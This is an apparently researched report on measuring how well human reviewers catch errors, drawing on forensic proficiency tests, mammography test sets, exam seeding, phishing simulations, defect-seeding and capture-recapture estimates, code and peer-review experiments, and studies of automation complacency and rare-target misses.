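Most crime laboratories rely on tests from commercial suppliers, and examiners know when they are being tested. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the firearms tests of Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier. Its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The error rate is usually 1% or less, but it was close to 20% in a 2023 test.

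Examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to say whether that gun had also fired four other bullets. It had fired none of them. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. The other three were much harder, and of 840 answers about them, 161 were false matches, 407 were inconclusive and 272 were correct eliminations.

The error rate calculated from those counts depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. False matches make up 19% of all answers, but 37% of the answers that reached a conclusion (Scurich and Albright put this at up to 35%). If inconclusive answers also count as wrong, the error rate is 68%. The supplier accepted inconclusive answers as correct, partly because they were the most common response. Changing the scoring rule between two years could therefore change the measured error rate more than any plausible gain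 or loss of skill would.

A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners ruled out swapped samples and concluded that the examiners had made real errors of judgement. Some had assumed that there must be a match somewhere. Scurich and Albright put more weight on the design of the test. The kits also differed. One committee member bought two and found that the bullets in only one had marks clear enough for a conclusion. The profession's skill is very unlikely to have collapsed in a single year, so the jump in errors mainly shows how little the earlier, easier tests could reveal.

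### The same sixty mammograms for everyone

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they know they are being tested. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe sets of 60 cases, issued twice a year, that mix difficult cancers with normal and benign cases (*Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*). The images come from real screening. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, experienced radiologists choose them from a national pool and use biopsy reports to mark where each cancer is. Readers view the cases in their own clinic and enter their findings on a website.

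Because everyone reads the same cases, nobody gets a lucky draw. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on one set. The newcomers found 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers 86%. Newcomers also wrongly recalled slightly fewer of the other cases, 14% against 16%, so part of the gap may come from greater reluctance to recall anyone. But d′ works out at about 1.7 for the newcomers and 2.1 for the experienced readers, which points to a difference in ability as well. (The abstract calls the newcomers worse on wrong recalls too, which contradicts its own percentages. Swapping the two figures would only widen the gap in d′.)

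If newcomers like these replaced a fifth of the experienced readers, the average share of cancers found would fall by nearly 3 percentage points. Averages from different years are harder to compare, because a new set of cases may be easier or more difficult than the last.

Researchers have also compared readers' test scores with their results in real screening. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, mention an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection. A larger comparison suggests a weaker link. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, used three years of real results to sort 447 readers into four groups by whether they were high or low on cancers found and on correct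 decisions not to recall. They then compared the groups' test performance using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case.

Readers who were low on both in real screening had lower test scores than those who found many cancers. The difference was statistically clear, but the reported F statistic of 5.61, with 3 and 443 degrees of freedom, implies that the grouping accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores:

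(3 × 5.61) / (3 × 5.61 + 443) ≈ 0.037

This result may understate the connection, because four groups are a crude summary of a reader's work and cancers are so rare in screening that chance has a large effect on even three years of real results. Still, it is weak support for using a reader's test score to predict their results in the clinic.

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, a much smaller study of 41 readers, compared readers' test results with later changes in their real detection rates. The change in detection rate had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of test cancers a reader found and −0.53 with correctly clearing healthy cases. Readers who readily recalled women in the test tended to increase their detection rates most, and some may have found more cancers simply by recalling more women.

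PERFORMS also tries to change how readers behave. In October 2021 it offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. The recall rate fell among the 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after it. That may be good for patients, but it makes results harder to compare over time, because a later fall in cancers found could reflect the stricter criterion for recall that the organisers had asked for, rather than a loss of skill.

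### Exam answers with a known mark

Exam boards in England can produce blind test items more easily, because thousands of pupils answer the same question. A senior examiner marks some of the answers in advance, and the marking software gives them to the other examiners as "seeds". Ofqual, England's exams regulator, reports in *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. Examiners generally do not know when a seed will appear and cannot see the agreed mark. A seed is also harder to spot than a forged police form, because it is a real pupil's work. Preparing seeds still takes too much work for subjects with few candidates, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018).

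The agreed, or "definitive", mark is less certain than a biopsy result. In an essay subject it is one experienced person's judgement, and another might reasonably differ by a mark or two. Ofqual used the seeds to estimate how often pupils receive the grade that definitive marking would have given them. Dickens reported in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that, for one English Literature paper, nearly half of pupils would not receive that grade.

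That figure depends on the exam as well as the examiners. Suppose an examiner's marks differ from the definitive ones by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4, and pupils are spread evenly across each grade. If each grade covers 8 marks, about 61% of pupils get the definitive grade. If a redesigned paper spreads each grade over 16 marks, the share rises to about 80%, even though the examiner marks just as consistently. A regulator watching for a decline in marking should therefore also track how far examiners' marks are from the definitive ones.

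Ofqual repeated its analysis, and Cambridge OCR's *Quality of marking remains stable* (2018) reported that consistency was stable. However, the series may miss a rise in poor marking, because Ofqual's *Quality of marking*, a guide for boards that submit seed data, excludes at least some examiners whom a board stopped from marking. Excluding them makes sense if other examiners re-mark their work, but a board that had to stop twice as many examiners could still report the same consistency among the rest. In a separate study in which examiners marked 100 complete scripts, Ofqual found slightly more disagreement than in the seed data.

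Dennis Sherwood, a critic of the grading system, argues in EdCentral that Ofqual should publish the metrics routinely. He points to about 330,000 challenges to grades in 2024, which uncovered 220,000 marking errors and changed almost 75,000 grades. These were natural errors that affected pupils, but the totals depend on which grades schools choose to challenge. They are therefore a poor measure of whether markers are improving, just as a count of rejected AI outputs is a poor measure of whether reviewers are improving.

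### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many organisations send harmless imitations to their staff and record who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent such imitations to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health in ten campaigns over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reported from the team's conference talk that training delivered through the exercises themselves reduced failures by only 1.7%.

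The trial could detect such a small effect because Ho and colleagues randomly assigned the training. Trained and untrained employees received the same emails, so a difficult email raised the click rate in both groups. An organisation that trains everyone and compares this spring's click rate with last spring's can't tell whether a change came from the training or from a difference in how hard the emails were.

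The share of employees who click at least once depends on how many test emails they receive. According to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, 56% clicked at least once. If everyone received ten emails and was equally likely to click each one, a click rate of about 8% per email would produce that figure. At the same rate, only 34% would have clicked at least once if they had received five emails. With ten emails, about 18% would click at least twice and 4% at least three times. In fact, more than a quarter clicked at least twice and nearly 10% at least three times, so some employees are probably much easier to fool than others.

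Comparing click rates between phishing campaigns is of little use unless the emails are equally hard to spot. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) addressed security chiefs who had to defend their training budgets when click rates would not fall. They argued that these chiefs should expect click rates to vary with the difficulty of the email. Their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developed a method for rating that difficulty and explains it in a user guide (NIST, 2023).

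The method rates the number and type of visible cues that could give the email away, and how well its story fits the people who receive it. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* describes rating this fit as low, medium or high, or with a score built from five elements on a five-point scale. A fake invoice with no spelling mistakes is hard for an accounts department and much easier for a team that never handles invoices. An organisation can then compare this year's hard emails with last year's.

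A reused email may not be as hard to spot as it was before, because how well it fits the recipient's situation depends on current events. A message about a new travel rule may be convincing only in the month the rule takes effect. The Phish Scale also does not measure false alarms. An employee who deletes every message from a stranger will never click, but may also delete messages from patients.

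### Deceiving and penalising staff

The obvious objection to unannounced testing is that the employer is deceiving its staff. A common answer is to announce the programme but not the individual tests, as Houston does with its analysts. Staff then know that they may be tested, and the employer still sees close to ordinary performance. This is a reasonable answer for a mock blood sample, which asks analysts to do only their usual job. It is less convincing for a phishing email that promises a bonus or hints at redundancies, though such an email may imitate a real attack well because it plays on people's hopes or fears. An employer can rule out those subjects, but the test will then overstate how well staff would resist a less scrupulous sender.

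Mock items can also affect people and systems outside the test. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) considered a disclosure that the Houston laboratory had accidentally uploaded two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the database that American police use to link suspects to crimes. The laboratory had a check meant to prevent this. People who plant errors to test reviewers therefore need a reliable way to remove them afterwards.

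Staff may object more strongly if a poor score could reduce their pay or lose them their job. Penalties also give them a reason to protect their score, by answering "inconclusive" when they suspect a test or by reporting every email as suspicious. But an exam board that finds an examiner marking badly can hardly let that person grade more pupils. The case for acting on individual results is strongest when each person has enough results to be reliable and someone else can review the work. An organisation can track a whole group over time without giving managers anyone's name.

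Hundl and colleagues describe a mistake that the laboratory handled without looking for someone to blame. In a mock drugs case, both the supervisor and the analyst missed a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. The laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver the evidence look at that box as well.

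## Experiments with defects planted in code and manuscripts

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in software to estimate how many defects remained after testing. Researchers have since planted defects in code and scientific manuscripts to see how many of them reviewers notice. Most of these experiments ran only once, so they can't show whether reviewers are improving. They do give some idea of how well people catch errors in other people's work and what can raise or lower the catch rate.

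### Estimating how many defects remain

Suppose that someone plants 50 defects in a program, and that reviewers find 30 of them along with 24 natural ones. Their catch rate for planted defects is 60%. If they caught natural defects at the same rate, the program had 24 / 0.6, or 40, natural defects to begin with, and 16 remain. As a formula, if reviewers find s of the S planted defects and n natural ones:

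estimated natural defects = n × S / s

Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to calculate confidence limits for this estimate in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981). The limits are wide when the numbers are this small. A rough 95% interval for the example runs from 29 to 56 natural defects, so 5 to 32 could remain.

That interval allows for chance, but it assumes that planted and natural defects are equally easy to find. If reviewers are only half as likely to find a natural defect as a planted one, they caught 30% of the natural defects, which means the program had 80 and 56 remain. The reviewers' results are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to detect that the assumption is wrong.

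A growing mismatch between planted and natural errors could mislead a laboratory about its own AI. Suppose the AI makes 40 errors in a batch of work this year and 40 in a similar batch next year, and reviewers catch 60% of planted errors both times. This year reviewers are as likely to find the natural errors as the planted ones, so they find 24 and the formula gives the correct total of 40. Next year they are half as likely to find the natural errors, so they find 12 and the formula gives 20. The laboratory would conclude that its AI's errors had halved, when the number that reviewers missed had risen from 16 to 28.

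### Using a second reviewer instead

Two reviewers who work separately can produce a similar estimate without anyone planting anything. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Software engineers adapted this method, called capture–recapture, to inspections of code and other documents. If one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second reviewer caught half of the defects that the first one found. If that reviewer also caught half of all defects, there were 30:

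estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different defects, so about five remain.

The overlap also gives a catch rate for natural errors. In the example, the second reviewer caught 50% of the first reviewer's defects, and the first caught 67% of the second's. A laboratory could have two people separately check the same sample of AI output every year and track these figures.

The method underestimates the total number of defects when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a program has 40 defects, and each reviewer catches 80% of the 20 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones. Each finds about 20 defects, but about 14 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 29. The calculated catch rate for each reviewer would be 68%, when the true figure is 50%. Defects that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the calculation. If a laboratory gave all its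 reviewers the same training or the same AI assistant, their lists might overlap more, and their apparent catch rates could rise even if they found no more errors. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on logic, their lists overlap less and the estimated total is too high.

More elaborate versions of the method allow for differences between reviewers or between defects. But Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared the estimates with the actual number of remaining defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* made this comparison using data from real inspections and found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of inspectors.

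### What developers notice in code review

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not mention security. Eighty participants reviewed code that was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a number, so users could enter a negative one to their own advantage. Both flaws come from trusting what a user types, but 65% of the first group found theirs, compared with only 21% of the second.

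Braz and colleagues then told all participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did. The remaining 60 participants still did not find the vulnerability in their code.

Some of the 20 who succeeded may have needed only a second look, not a warning. A follow-up, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by assigning the instructions at random. Its 150 participants reviewed code with two planted flaws. One was an outdated method of scrambling passwords, and the other wrote users' passwords to an error log. Some participants got no special instructions, while others heard that the researchers were interested in security.

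| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Outdated password method (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Passwords in the error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The 2021 figures in the last column are running totals for people who looked twice, while the 2022 figures come from a separate group. Two other groups in 2022 received the security instructions plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a seven-item one tailored to the code. Neither checklist improved detection significantly. According to the paper's summary, participants who focused on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws and all three instructed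 groups, the share found rose about four and a half times, from 12% to 54%.

Many reviewers could evidently recognise these flaws but weren't looking for them. One participant who missed the passwords in the log said they had been reviewing for structure and readability. A small change in the instructions between tests could therefore affect the catch rate more than years of learning or forgetting would. A test that participants know is about security will also overstate how many vulnerabilities they catch in ordinary reviews.

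Neither experiment can show how much of the gain came from greater suspicion, because all the code reviewed contained a vulnerability. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that such reviews are not very effective. In that experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for seven known vulnerabilities in a small web application. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have been differences in how readily they reported a problem.

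The order of files can also affect which defects reviewers find. In an online experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with defects in two different files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. If 60% of reviewers would find that defect in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect. A testing programme that always plants its errors at the end of a change could therefore report a lower catch rate than one that spreads them across the files.

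### When reviewers get help from an AI

An AI reviewer can make a review look more thorough without uncovering more of the planted defects. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, who worked either alone or from an AI-written review. Developers reported an average of 11.8 issues when they started from a GPT-4 review and 7.7 when they worked alone, but their odds of finding any given planted issue were practically the same. The experiment was too small to rule out that the AI's review halved or doubled those odds.

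The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone. In a third condition, the supposed AI review listed every planted issue, and developers usually kept them all. The catch rate in that condition therefore mostly reflects the quality of the list rather than what the developers could have found by themselves.

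Time spent looking at code is also a poor substitute for a catch rate. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. Labels attributed some passages to an AI, although people had written all of them. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, but did not scan them more closely. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults, so the results don't show whether the extra time helped.

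### Errors planted in scientific papers

Peer reviewers for medical journals have missed most planted errors in several experiments. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number. However, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. A journal that tracked only verdicts would therefore have seen a change in its reviewers' behaviour, even though there was no detectable change in how many errors they found.

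Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in what appears to be the same experiment recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted more. Someone who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep listing its faults. A programmer who finds one serious bug in a bad piece of AI-written code might likewise send it back without listing the others. Planting only one error per item would avoid this problem.

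In a larger trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed reviews by 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

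The averages alone can't show whether the rise from 2.58 to 3.0 came from practice or from an easier third paper, because everyone reviewed the papers in the same order. If half the reviewers had received the papers in reverse order, the researchers could have compared how reviewers did on the same paper early and late in the series.

The trial randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training, so it could measure the effect of training. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. Training raised the catch rate by roughly 10 percentage points. The trained groups also recommended rejection more often, in 92% and 84% of cases, compared with 76% for the untrained group. Since every paper contained planted errors, it's unclear whether trained reviewers had become better judges or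 just more critical.

The benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. The untrained group also caught almost half an error fewer, on average, in the second paper than in the first, either because the second paper was harder or because reviewers put in less effort. A journal that had trained nobody could easily have mistaken this drop for a loss of skill. Other research gives little reason to expect more from short courses. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

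### Omissions and AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them, with no human reviewers for comparison. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak cites similar results from another research group, whose best setup caught 71.6% of planted errors across eight fields. Developers have upgraded many of the models since Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so the ranking is less useful than the pattern of errors.

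All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. A careful reader should ask about the missing statements, because selective reporting is easier to hide without them. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, and making a harder set required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

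The pooled results also show why capture–recapture can fail even with many reviewers. All 11 systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Nobody would have known about the seven missed errors if Litvak had not planted them.

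Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors. Some of its other comments may have identified real weaknesses in the original papers, and some may have been wrong. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so they may have done better partly because they were readier to criticise. An AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

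Studies of code review also have to define a catch. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) compared AI reviewers on 31 proposed code changes with known vulnerabilities. The commercial tool CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16, so its catch rate was 77% or 52%, depending on which is counted. The gap was largest for the 14 vulnerabilities where something was missing from the code. CodeRabbit blocked nine of those changes but identified the vulnerability in three. The same choice of measure arises when testing people. A reviewer who rejects a faulty change because of a badly named function has protected the user this time, but may well approve the same fault in tidier code.

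### How closely planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors can match natural ones in type and still differ in difficulty. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* used an existing classification of the issues reviewers find in real projects. About 77% of those issues concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and the rest whether it worked. The planted issues had a similar split in the Java programs (78% and 22%) but a less similar one in the Python programs (64% and 36%). However, a classification based on what reviewers found cannot include the kinds of defect they always missed.

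A study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, compared 114 real security issues raised in code reviews with 71 that reviewers had missed. Reviewers mostly missed issues specific to the programming language, such as buffer overflows, or to the subject matter of the code. Test designers who choose planted errors from textbooks may leave these issues out.

Experiments on AI reviewers suggest how much that choice could matter. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI model reviewed five short functions, each with one classic planted bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years. It caught all five in every run. When the bugs required knowledge of the code's subject, its catch rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In every run on a function that estimated rates between known points, the model flagged how the data was sorted but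 missed the incorrect method of calculation. Four models from three companies or families showed a similar spread. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results show that the range is wide more reliably than they estimate the average.

Research on automated testing is more reassuring. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found that sets of tests that caught more artificial faults also tended to catch more real ones. But automated tests run the code, while reviewers mostly read it, and a fault that crashes a program at once can be very hard to spot by reading. The study also compared sets of tests with each other, so its finding doesn't imply that artificial and real faults are caught at the same rate.

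Litvak suggests correcting for the mismatch by applying what is in effect Mills's formula to each type of error separately. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type that they find would count as ten. This would help if the planted mix of error types differed from the natural one, but it still assumes that errors of the same type are equally hard to catch. It also fails for any type of planted error that nobody catches, because the formula then divides by zero.

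### Consent

Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether review would catch them. The maintainers had not agreed to take part. In the dispute that followed in 2021, they barred the university from contributing and spent time rechecking its earlier patches, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Under Houston's approach, which announces the programme but not the individual tests, someone in charge of the project would have had to agree first and make sure the flaws never reached users.

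### Judging a first result

If a laboratory tests its reviewers for the first time and they catch 30% of planted errors, it cannot conclude that AI has made them careless, because the BMJ's reviewers did about as well on papers that people had written. A low figure also means little unless the laboratory knows which errors it planted, because reviewers catch some kinds far more often than others. Developers reviewing code without any mention of security caught 65% of SQL injections but only 3% of passwords written to a log.

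## Experiments on automation complacency and rare errors

A reviewer pool can catch a smaller share of errors from one year to the next without losing any skill. When an automated system usually works, people tend to check it less than they should, which psychologists call automation complacency. When errors are rare, people also become less willing to call anything an error. Both effects could grow as AI improves, so a laboratory needs to know roughly how large they are before it treats a falling catch rate as a loss of skill.

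### Monitoring automation that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a job they do badly. Designers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person would, and then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. But even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the machine decides faster or uses more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision in real time.

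*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges. The software corrected most faults, and participants had to notice the ones it missed. They caught about 82% of its failures when its reliability changed every ten minutes, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The gap was substantial after about 20 minutes.

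*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 participants, in enough detail to rule out some other explanations. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. In the constant condition, the software missed two of them for half the participants and seven for the other half, and the two halves did not differ significantly. In the varying condition, the software alternated between missing two and missing seven, so the average number of failures was the same in both conditions. Participants therefore seem to have relaxed because the software was predictable, although with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the software's failure rate.

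Both groups had caught most faults when they did the whole job by hand, so lack of skill does not explain the gap either. The software stopped correcting faults for the last 20 minutes. The group used to constant reliability then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

People in these experiments became complacent only when they had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The researchers had also told participants in the main experiment to focus on the two manual tasks, which probably encouraged them to neglect the gauges. If a laboratory frees its reviewers from other duties for a test, they could therefore do very well on it but still miss many errors on a busy day.

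A later test of airport staff suggests the same thing. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research institute that also sells screening software, describes screeners who searched simulated bags for an hour. Their catch rate did not fall, even without breaks. But CASRA acknowledges that the screeners knew they were being tested and may have tried harder than usual.

In the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They connect complacency with automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias can lead to omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, or commission errors, where someone acts on bad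 advice. They argue that both complacency and automation bias depend on where people direct their attention, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

### The effect of seeing a system fail

Letting people see a system fail can reduce complacency more than warning them that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it work perfectly.

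In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only a warning, 80% did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the software fail. When it missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a single failure seems to have made the first group more watchful.

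When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all students accepted it, and those who had seen missed alarms did about as badly as the others. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded.

If the same is true of AI output, planted errors may improve checking only for the kinds of error planted. If a laboratory planted security flaws in code every month, reviewers might learn to look for security flaws but pay no more attention than before to faulty statistics. The catch rate would rise, but reviewers would still miss natural errors in the statistics as often as before.

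Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether seeing a wrong diagnosis affects whether people accept a later one. They gave 88 engineering students a similar simulation, and for half of them the software's first diagnosis was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the software gave every student a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen a failure, 2 accepted it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

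These results suggest that experiencing failures can reduce automation bias even if a warning does little. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In the longer version of the experiment, students who had seen an early failure still checked more of the relevant information two hours later, but reviewers in a laboratory might go weeks without noticing an error.

The 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis also show why records of checking can mislead. Six of them had skipped some of the information they needed. The other five had opened all of it and would have looked thorough in a log of opened files. But four of these five seemed not to have taken in what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

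### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Most participants in a recent medical trial did not notice that an AI had become unreliable. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation.

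The researchers had edited the AI's advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants corrected 58% of its errors there. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would have corrected about half. After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

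Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This was meant to make them less inclined to adopt the AI's answer, since they would already have formed a view. It did not help. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's advice first.

Among participants who judged the heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of initial answers did not change significantly across the four blocks. In the last three blocks, their initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's claimed accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Their confidence in their initial answers fell even though those answers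 were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

The malfunction in the trial was serious and lasted only 40 recordings, and all participants completed the blocks in the same order, so the figures may not apply to a slower or subtler decline. The trial does show that people's unaided ability can stay the same while their performance with an AI gets much worse. A laboratory that tested people only without AI would have missed the problem.

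Participants in the heart-sound trial made their judgements without seeing the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that such feedback makes a large difference to how persuasive an AI assistant is. People discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

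The questions were hard enough that people had little to test the advice against. In a preliminary study, participants chose the right one of two answers only 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Expert reviewers should often be able to judge an AI's output for themselves, although *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

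What a laboratory tells reviewers after a test can therefore affect the next result. If it shows them every planted error they missed, they have evidence that they trusted the AI too much. If it reveals nothing, a reviewer who approved a planted error may trust the AI a little more afterward. Catch rates from two years are hard to compare if the laboratory gave feedback in only one of them.

### Why people miss rare targets

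People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated system to rely on. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In these data, the miss rate rose by about 13 or 14 percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

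In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, not to a loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a good one when targets became rare again.

Trained staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport security officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in the first three blocks, half did in the fourth, and threats were rare again in the fifth. Officers were better at finding threats when they were common. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, after receiving feedback in the fourth. They had good reason to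 try hard throughout, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain why they missed more of the rare threats.

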